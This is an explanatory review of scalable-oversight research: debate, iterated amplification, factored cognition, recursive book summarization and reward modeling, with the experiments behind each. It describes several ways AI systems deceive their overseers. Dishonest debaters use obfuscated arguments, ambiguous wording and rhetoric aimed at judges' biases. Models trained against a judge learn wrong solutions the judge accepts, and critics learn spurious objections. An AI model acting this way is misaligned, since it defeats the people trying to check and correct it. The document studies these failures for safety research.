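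This debate follows one line of argument and leaves out others, such as beaches and prices. Its result still counts as evidence about them, because a skilled Alice would have raised a stronger objection if she had one. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't tell which of two opening moves is better, but she can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

### Lying and refuting a lie

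The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, telling the truth is an agent's best strategy for winning. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, and they give an example of why it might. Alice and Bob see a photograph of a cat that the judge can't see, and Bob has to pretend that it shows a dog. Alice points to a spot and says it is the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit the rest of the picture, and Alice can refute him by finding one that doesn't. Each debater can reveal a single pixel to the judge, so Alice wins once they disagree about one pixel. In informal games on a website the researchers built, the honest player usually won.

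Debate could also help with informed oversight. An opponent who knew which book a plagiarist had copied could name it, and the judge would only have to compare two texts. This only works if the opponent knows the source. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each agent see the other's internal activity. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

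### What a limited judge could decide in theory

To estimate how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can answer, Irving and colleagues modeled the judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can answer only questions it can solve within that time. If one agent gives it a proof to check, it can also answer questions in NP, the class whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to verify. If two agents debate optimally for a polynomial number of turns, it can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them directly would take exponentially long.

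Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173, with 97 below 512 and 76 from 512 up. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 75, so he challenges that count. Alice has to split it into two smaller counts, at least one of which must be false, and Bob again challenges a false one. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Apart from some addition, this easy test is all the judge has to do. For all numbers of up to 300 digits, the same debate would take about 1,000 rounds, while counting the primes one by one would be impossible.

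The theorem assumes a judge who never makes mistakes and agents with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it to mean that, in principle, the judge's limits need not limit what debate can teach an agent.

### A neural network as judge

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both agents saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they took turns revealing. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, so the experiment involved no human judgment.

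| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest agent wins, liar must commit to one digit | Honest agent wins, liar need not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

In the experiment, debate made a poor judge much more accurate, especially when the dishonest debater had to commit to a false digit in advance. The debaters were search programs that could query the judge while choosing their pixels, so the experiment did not test whether training produces honest agents.

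Debate reduced the total number of errors, but those that remained were largely systematic ones that the search had found. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits. In debates, successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and a 4 was particularly easy to pass off as a 9. The researchers suspected the cause was a rule that agents could reveal only pixels with ink on them, which prevented an honest agent from showing a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

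### What the proposal left to experiments with people

Irving and colleagues listed many reasons to worry about debate, and several concern the judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. The researchers suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, selecting or training better ones, or finding out which questions people can't judge with confidence.

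A judge may also fail to understand the debate. Suppose the agents disagree about a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics she has never studied. They can narrow the dispute to one logical step, and she can check that the conclusion follows without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. They also doubted that people could follow a debate of 100 statements, even if each statement were easy to check. Some questions also require weighing many pieces of weak evidence, but a debate follows only one line of argument.

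"AI safety via debate" offers a partial remedy for questions that are too hard. An agent should be able to win by arguing that nobody can know the answer, provided its opponent can't show otherwise. Admitting ignorance would then be acceptable, but the paper warns that "successful lies could be disastrous". Debate can supply a fact the judge lacks, but she still has to give it the proper weight. The paper concludes that whether people can do this well enough is an empirical question.

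In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell describe debate as an amplifier that makes good judges better and weak judges worse. A judge who is willing to correct a bias once someone points it out might reach unbiased verdicts, but one who enjoys having the bias confirmed would train agents to confirm it. If this is right, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether people were above it.

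"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed experiments in which people play both the debaters and the judge, so that researchers could start before AI systems were able to debate. The experiments would test how good untrained people are at judging, whether tests can identify good judges, whether judging skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether training or teamwork improves it. They have to use questions with known answers, although debate is meant for questions whose answers aren't known. They also need skilled liars, because an honest debater who beats a clumsy liar might lose to a better one.

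In a small trial the researchers ran, two experts in theoretical computer science debated a technical question in front of a layperson, who sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert did not notice the mistake, so did not correct it. In the next debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on a series of debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. The first judges, recruited online, performed poorly, partly because they were inattentive. Later judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

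Dishonest debaters also found many ways to cheat. Some avoided precise answers, so Barnes and Christiano made both sides state explicit claims and then argue about one disputed claim at a time. Others used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To counter this, the new rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater that hadn't seen the rest of the debate. With human debaters, a teammate took the place of the copy.

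Even after these changes, a dishonest debater can build a long argument in which almost every step is true and neither side knows where the false one is. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime although nobody has published its factors. The honest debater cites a standard test showing that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number.

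A judge could learn to distrust this argument, because factoring is known to be hard, so failing to find the error means little. The trick also works more generally. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false. The liar can split each of these in a similar way, and exactly one of the resulting four claims will be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 100 of them has about a 10 percent chance of finding the false one.

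Changing how strict the judge is doesn't help, because the liar wins if she accepts long arguments in which nobody has found a mistake, and honest debaters with long but correct arguments lose if she rejects them. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct flawed arguments of this kind for every physics question they had studied, though they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

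The trick invalidates the reasoning behind the PSPACE result. Bob wins the debate about primes because he knows which half of the count is wrong, but a debater with limited computing power may know only that the total is wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can do only polynomial computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions whose proof is short enough for a debater to write out in full. Experts often know more than they can prove in this way, because their confidence comes from having seen many similar cases. Christiano had raised the same difficulty about agents that absorb patterns from training data and can't explain them to an overseer.

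### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation and a dishonest one gains no advantage from using exponentially more. The honest debater must be able to carry out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, even though the judge checks only a few of them. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), this may be infeasible because a computation can be short in terms an AI system understands but far too long to write out in terms a person understands. The debaters could use the short version to decide which parts of the long one to examine, but natural ways of doing so make obfuscated arguments possible again.

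Prover-estimator debate, published in 2025, addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments. One agent, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. This is also hard for a dishonest prover that doesn't know where the flaw is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a further protocol, counts prover-estimator debate as progress on the problem.

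The guarantee for honest provers depends on a stability assumption, that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps and needs all of them. The conclusion is about 90 percent likely if each step is 99.99 percent likely to be true, but only about 37 percent likely if each step is 99.9 percent likely. An estimator can't be expected to tell these cases apart, so an honest prover needs an argument that is less sensitive to such small differences, and some true conclusions may not have one.

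### Tests of judges since 2024

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. Some of the best early results for debate came from questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between language models helped weaker judges in this setting. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, found weaker and less consistent benefits when judges could see everything. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from quoting evidence that the judge would not otherwise see.

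Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the hidden text. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the strong model also defended its solution. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

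Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The gain came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, and approving a wrong solution is the error that does the most damage in training. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs where it didn't help, judges often just summarized what the critic had said. Because they tested only five pairs, the researchers present these conditions as a hypothesis. They found that leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit.

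For human judges, the most direct recent evidence comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement and, in four of the experiments, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 before choosing again. In the fifth, the consultancy experiment, a single copy argued for one of the statements. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a mistaken belief about the general topic. They also gave similar debates to language models, including some without any planted beliefs:

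| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people significantly and consultancy didn't, but the consultancy group started with more correct answers, which weakens the comparison. The final accuracy is modest, since guessing would give 50 percent. If the errors were random and evenly divided between false approvals and false rejections, a signal that is right 57.6 percent of the time would keep only about 15 percent of its useful strength. Among the language models, GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma got much worse. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not statistically significant.

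Carro and colleagues' results also bear on two remedies suggested in 2018. Voting helped, but discussing the debate in a group beforehand added no further benefit. People's confidence also helped identify accurate judgments. Those rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence were 75 percent accurate, but they made up only 27.6 percent of all judgments. A developer could use those verdicts and set the others aside, but would then have no verdict on most questions.

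The models in these debates weren't trained to win, so the results reveal little about how people would cope with an agent that had learned their weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) comes closer to testing this by giving one side of a debate rhetorical strategies that target known human biases. The study first screened the debates with a language model and kept only those in which the strategy changed the model's verdict. It can therefore look for weaknesses in human judges, but not estimate how often ordinary debates exploit them.

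### Training debaters against a judge

The 2018 proposal was to use debate in training, where a model can learn to exploit any weakness in its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers. In the ordinary version, it read each solution and decided whether to reward it. In the debate version, it also read a critique by a second agent. That agent earned more reward when the judge rewarded the solution less.

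Under ordinary training, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7 percent compared with 72.6 percent under ordinary training. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3 percent. Holding accuracy near its peak matters more than the small gain, because a developer who can't check answers doesn't know when to stop training.

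The result depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long text. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless designers restrict the players. They also report that in a similar experiment with easier problems, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that solutions improved while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

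In the DeepMind experiment, limits of up to 150 words prevented long but empty objections. Such limits also restrict an honest critic, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error carefully.

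## Iterated amplification and tasks too complex for a person to judge

Iterated amplification gives a person only pieces of a question small enough for her to handle, whereas the judge in a debate still has to reach a verdict on the whole question. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* because, as they write in the abstract, having people demonstrate or judge performance fails when a task is too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. Their examples include economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network.

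A person could judge an economic policy by watching growth for several years, but that is too slow for training. Developers therefore tend to choose something they can measure quickly, such as how satisfied users say they are. Christiano and colleagues warn that an agent trained to maximize reported satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

### The training loop

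The method needs a person, H, and a model, X, that answers questions.

1. H receives a question and asks a smaller one that would help her answer it.
2. A copy of X answers. H reads the answer and asks another question, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines what she has learned into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts X to give that answer directly, without the steps in between.

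At first the model X answers at random, so the human H can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then pass such questions to X and work on slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer too. The method works as long as H and several copies of X together do better than X alone. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and this model produces most of the training data.

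Suppose the human H always asks the model X three smaller questions, and X learns perfectly. After one round, an answer from X matches the work of one person. After two rounds it matches the work of four people, and after ten rounds about 29,500. X doesn't have to reason the way such a team would, because H splits questions only to produce training data.

### Splitting a question about a transit system

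Christiano and colleagues use the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. H could ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. Suppose the choice is between a tram line and a bus network. With made-up figures, the question about cost might split like this:

- **What would each design cost to build?** One copy of X finds that similar tram lines cost $60 million per kilometer. Another finds that this line is 10 kilometers long and needs a $120 million bridge. The tram would therefore cost $720 million. Other copies estimate $150 million for the buses.
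- **What would each cost to run?** The buses would cost $40 million a year more than the tram.
- **How much should future costs count compared with costs today?** H has to decide this, perhaps after asking about interest rates.

If future costs count in full, the buses' extra running costs come to $950 million over 20 years, and the tram is cheaper. If H discounts future costs by 5 percent a year, they come to about $650 million, and the tram is more expensive. The answer depends on a value judgment that H makes when she combines the parts. Christiano and colleagues wanted it to depend on her judgment because they had no outside measure of a good answer and hoped X would learn H's values from the way she combined the smaller answers.

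### What the person still has to do well

H has to find a useful way to split each question. Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. They say that the copies can work one after another, that the split can be inefficient, and that even a team that does only 10 percent better than a single copy provides a useful training signal. They also point out that organizations often outperform individuals. But some expert knowledge may not split into small steps at all, a difficulty that Barnes and Christiano later met in their debate experiments.

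She also has to recognize a bad answer to a small question and combine the good ones correctly. If she makes a systematic error, X learns it, and the help she gets in the next round contains it too. Rare random errors can also add up. Suppose each piece of work has a 1 percent chance of containing an error that spoils the final answer. A team of 13 would be right about 88 percent of the time, but a team of 121, which has two more levels, would be right only about 30 percent of the time. H can do better if she notices when answers don't fit together.

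H depends on the copies to tell her what they know, so the informed oversight problem arises again. In the 2018 version, X learns by imitating the team's answers, so it gets no reward for making an answer look better than it is. However, Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the team and training X to maximize it. That training would reward X for exploiting the team's mistakes.

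### Experiments with a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five kinds of puzzles with definite answers. They replaced H with a hand-written program that split each question by a fixed rule.

| Task | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after a shuffle is repeated many times? | Do half the repetitions, then the other half | 7,000 |
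| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Find the values of those variables first | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labeled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Find the first point on the route and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
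| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern such as 0∗∗1∗∗ add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks without seeing those answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct examples, while the program that stood in for H had to show how to split questions only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. If the same holds for real tasks, people would have to provide far less than a full set of solutions.

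The experiment shows that the loop can be stable without an outside measure of success. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test whether people can split interesting real-world tasks or whether a model could learn such messy splits. The program's rules were correct for every question it received, and it always got the right answer when it looked up basic facts, such as whether two points were connected. A person comparing transit systems does not have rules or facts that reliable.

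### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, studied the missing human part under the name factored cognition, in which people solve a complex problem by splitting it into pieces that each make sense to someone who doesn't know the whole. This is harder than ordinary teamwork, in which everyone usually knows the team's goal.

In an experiment from September to November 2018, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in a total of 48 hours. One player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the longest chain, a one-line bug persisted to the last of 41 players because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant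 recalled spending an entire turn reading what others had tried.

Goldhaber and Evans present the experiment as exploratory. The players had little practice, many problems received only a few turns, and nobody ran a careful comparison with people working alone. Players also passed one growing document down a line, whereas iterated amplification hands out separate questions. Still, the experiment shows that a person can use up much of a short turn understanding the problem.

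### Splitting the judgment instead of the task

Ought next tried separate questions, but found that splitting any interesting task produced an extremely large number of them. In March 2019 it began splitting the evaluation of finished answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge must decide what a music review says while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts who have read the whole review propose different answers, and one of them is trying to deceive her. She can ask up to six questions. Both experts reply to each one, and a new judge with the same limits decides which reply is honest.

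This did not keep the work small either. One game ran for over two months, with 42 questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and did not reach a verdict. Ought had hoped players would discover good strategies through competition, but found that most strategies suited only this particular game. It concluded that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably.

Ought (2020) later ran a simpler test in which experts wrote true or false claims about film reviews and supported each one with a short argument. Most arguments had a main claim, several smaller claims and quotations from the review. Another expert could add quotations as rebuttals. Several judges rated each step of an argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

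Without any argument, judges did no better than chance. With the longer arguments, the best settings accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 percent. Those settings rejected a step if any judge thought it very unlikely, but Ought chose them after seeing the results. With the median judge's rating and a stricter cutoff, accuracy fell to 55 percent. Single-step arguments reached 65 percent with their own best settings, so the experiment did not establish that splitting an argument further helped.

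The mistakes were partly systematic. Judges disagreed widely, but on most steps their average estimate was above 50 percent, even when the expert had written a false claim. They also missed gaps in the evidence. In one example, a reviewer was glad that a film banned in China was reaching audiences elsewhere, and the argument's conclusion was that he was glad its political message was spreading. He actually valued the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked this leap, and it couldn't be pointed out in the rebuttal because no quotation from the review contained the missing information.

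### Summarizing books that the labelers had not read

OpenAI tried splitting up a more practical task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels. Labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary. Collecting such summaries for training would have cost over 50 times as much per example as the method they used.

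The researchers used a fixed rule to cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. At each level it also received summaries of what came before. Labelers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts. The researchers trained the model on both, using a reward model for the comparisons.

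Wu and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They also relate it to recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems. Because nobody had to decide how to divide a book, the experiment mainly tested whether people can judge the parts and whether the parts combine into a good whole.

Wu and colleagues stress in the abstract that labelers could supervise the model quickly "despite not having read the entire books themselves". But the labelers judged something narrower than the quality of a book summary, because at the higher levels they compared a new summary only with the summaries it was based on, not with the corresponding pages of the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model misread this as a proposal of marriage. A labeler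 at the next level who saw only the resulting summary would have to count a repeated "proposal" as accurate.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers consult the original text, and thought this might have reduced the accumulation of errors. They did not because their models could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and because doing so would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work harder.

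To test the finished summaries, the researchers had two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, write their own summaries, and rate the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 percent scored 5, ratings that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. They often read like lists of events, and the model frequently confused characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

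Whole-book summaries also received significantly lower ratings than the individual steps, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that build up from one level to the next. Developers who saw only the ratings of individual steps would therefore have overestimated the quality of the whole-book summaries. People could discover the difference here by reading the books, but nobody could make the same check on a task too large for any person, which is the kind of task iterated amplification is meant to help with.

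Splitting the task may cause some of the loss. A detail in a mystery novel may seem unimportant until the last chapter, and resentment between two characters may build through hints each too small to include in a chapter summary. A labeler could judge every step carefully and still approve a summary that misses the theme. More training at the higher levels did not clearly help, and the last model trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain this, but one possible reason is that labelers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

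### The approach in 2025 and 2026

None of these experiments ran the complete loop from the 2018 paper with people. Christiano and colleagues used a program to split questions, Ought used people but did not train a model on their combined work, and Wu and colleagues used a fixed rule to split tasks. Ought planned to test larger arguments after its film-review experiment. A reader of the announcement, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, found nothing more recent and later asked whether that experiment had been the last.

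Current language models can take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split a book into parts to summarize it. But a labeler who hasn't read the book still needs some way to check the summary.

Research on debate still uses splitting for this purpose. In prover-estimator debate, an AI agent splits the question, so the person no longer has to find a good way to do so. However, the guarantee for honest agents depends on the stability assumption.

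## Reward modeling and the premise that evaluating is easier than producing

Splitting a book into passages helps a labeler who can't judge the whole book. An AI assistant could also help her check it. In November 2018, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a research agenda around such assistants.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposes a way to train agents that behave as their users intend. Its method, reward modeling, is the training loop from 2017. The method has to keep working for agents more capable than people, and it has to be cheap enough that developers have no reason to skip it. It is expected to produce systems that people can confidently call better aligned than existing ones, but not to solve every safety problem.

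### Two assumptions

The agenda rests on two assumptions. Assumption 1 is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". Leike and colleagues point out that most people can learn what others want, and that machine learning systems can learn hard-to-define concepts well, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labeled examples. They acknowledge that deliberately altered inputs can fool trained models and that models do poorly on cases unlike their training data, but they don't think this contradicts the assumption.

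Assumption 2, the evaluation premise, holds that for many but not all of the tasks people want to solve, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Easier can mean that evaluation takes less labor, less effort or fewer insights. Leike and colleagues also allow a formal definition based on the time a computer would need.

If the premise holds, a user can train an agent to do things she couldn't do herself. A user who plays Go badly can still see who won. The agent then has to work out through reinforcement learning which moves mattered, something she would have needed to know to demonstrate good play.

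However, even if evaluating takes less effort than producing, training depends on the evaluations being accurate. Judging a clip of OpenAI's robot hand took people far less effort than programming a grasp would have, but they still approved a fake grasp.

Leike and colleagues make an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Anyone can answer "yes" when asked whether a dam will survive the next big flood, but judging that answer takes the same engineering study as working it out. They suggest asking for an explanation too, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. For the dam, an engineer would provide her calculations, and another engineer could check them.

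This remedy also assumes that explanations are easier to evaluate than to produce. It fails if wrong explanations look as good as right ones. In Ought's film-review experiment, judges thought most steps of an argument were probably valid even when the expert had written a false claim. It also fails if an agent has a reliable answer that it can't explain, which is why Christiano had called good explanations a tall order.

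Leike and colleagues caution that success is not guaranteed and that their agenda should not be read as a plan that will achieve alignment if carried out. It lists research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can scale. They say the approach's greatest weakness might be that an agent could exploit errors in the reward model. A better reward model would fix this in principle, but they leave open whether one can be built in practice.

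### Assistants that help with evaluation

Leike and colleagues give examples of tasks that unaided people can't evaluate. Machine code is too technical, and a corporate network or a folded protein is too complex. The internal activity of a neural network involves too many numbers, and a new gene in an ecosystem takes too long to show its effects. They propose recursive reward modeling for such tasks. A user first trains a simple agent whose work she can judge alone. That agent helps her evaluate a more capable agent, which helps her evaluate the next one. The method is a form of iterated amplification, but the user splits up the evaluation instead of the task.

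Suppose a user wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Judging each attempt would mean reading a whole book. Assistants could summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each assistant deals with one aspect of the book and writes much less text than the novelist. Most educated people could do these jobs, so the user can train the assistants with ordinary feedback.

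In another example, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper. A second agent checks whether the experiments are sound, the result is new and interesting, and the paper reports the result clearly and accurately. Leike and colleagues argue that assessing research is often much easier than doing it, since peer reviewers routinely assess papers.

The user has to divide the evaluation into parts that cover everything she cares about. If she leaves out an aspect, Leike and colleagues warn, the new agent may optimize it in an undesirable direction. The plagiarized novel that Taylor and colleagues described in 2016 could easily have a coherent plot, correct spelling, convincing characters and flowing prose. A user who thought of plagiarism could add an assistant to check for it, but that assistant would have to find the source. To catch omissions, Leike and colleagues suggest that one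 agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal neglects.

As the chain of agents grows, the user has to trust the assistants with a larger share of the evaluation, so it is crucial that errors don't accumulate along the chain. If each agent adds an error rate of 1 percent and also inherits half of its predecessor's, the error rate levels off at 2 percent, however long the chain becomes. If each agent instead inherits one and a half times its predecessor's rate, the error rate passes 13 percent at the fifth agent and 49 percent at the eighth.

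Leike and colleagues did not know which pattern to expect. They suggested that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, might keep errors small. They thought that if someone could prove a limit on the errors, and if reward modeling works at each step, one could argue that the whole chain is aligned, much as in a proof by induction.

### What the comparison with P and NP assumes

Leike and colleagues support the premise that evaluating is easier than producing with a comparison from computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can verify quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP includes some problems that a computer can't solve quickly.

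Their example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks for a round trip through a network of towns that visits each town exactly once. With 20 towns there are about 60 quadrillion possible orders. Known algorithms don't have to try them all, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of towns. Checking a proposed route is quick, because it only requires confirming that a road connects each town to the next and that every town appears once.

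A person can check a proposed route because she knows the complete criterion, which is that the route must use existing roads and visit every town once. Nobody can write a complete criterion for a good novel or a good transit system. Leike and colleagues wanted to learn rewards from people partly because some intentions may have no simple, precise definition, so the comparison with checking a route is weakest for the tasks that most need their method.

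The route also contains everything needed to check it, so computer scientists call it a certificate. When no round trip exists, nobody knows of a short certificate that would always prove it. Finding the shortest round trip raises the same difficulty, because the checker can measure a proposed route but can't easily confirm that no shorter one exists.

Many safety questions resemble these harder versions. To approve a program as secure, an evaluator must conclude that it has no exploitable flaw, and the code doesn't come with a proof of that. The long-term effects of releasing a new gene don't appear in the proposal to release it, so careful reading can't reveal them all.

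The comparison also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. If her map shows a bridge that closed last year, she will approve routes that cross it. An agent that finds such routes easier to construct will learn to propose them, and checking the same map again won't reveal the error.

Leike and colleagues extend the comparison to cases in which an assistant helps. One agent proposes a plan *x*, and a second looks for its worst flaw, *y*. In logical notation the goal is

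∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*)

which means that there is a plan *x* that holds up against every objection *y*. The user judges one objection at a time. More rounds of assistance allow her to handle more complicated statements, much as longer debates extend what a limited judge can decide. She could then approve a program as secure without checking every line, provided that the assistant finds a flaw whenever there is one.

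### The dispute over the premise

Four years later, Leike was leading alignment research at OpenAI, and the evaluation premise had a larger role because OpenAI wanted AI systems to do alignment research while people evaluated it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, customers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers can assess their staff's work in much less time than it took to do.

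For research, he cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet reviewing committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree 62.5 percent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since reviewers may share a blind spot.

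Leike's other examples have a similar weakness. He notes that a sport has to be easy to judge or nobody would watch it. Yet expert spectators misjudged AlphaGo's move 37 even though they could see the whole board.

Leike acknowledges important exceptions. Nutritional supplements often lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim, because testing them takes expensive laboratory equipment that buyers don't have. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Outputs designed to mislead may also be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. Finally, Leike doubts that reviewing code is always easier than writing it when the reviewer can't safely run it, since rewriting the program from scratch might take less work than finding a hidden flaw. The last two exceptions could both apply to code from an AI system that nobody trusts yet.

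Leike proposes discarding any work that people can't rigorously evaluate, even if some of it is good. Wei Dai had suggested much the same policy to Christiano, who thought it might make an agent much less useful. Leike considers that loss more acceptable for an AI system that does alignment research, because such a system doesn't have to compete with other products. The policy protects people only when they realize that they can't evaluate something, so it doesn't help a reviewer who is confident in a wrong verdict.

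He also argues that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers face the same problem, because someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else to use the solution. This shows why the premise matters, but it isn't evidence that the premise is true. Human researchers also usually try to be right, while training on reviewers' approval pushes an AI system toward whatever reviewers approve. The speaker in a recorded talk on automating alignment emphasizes that some parts of this research seem easier to evaluate than others.

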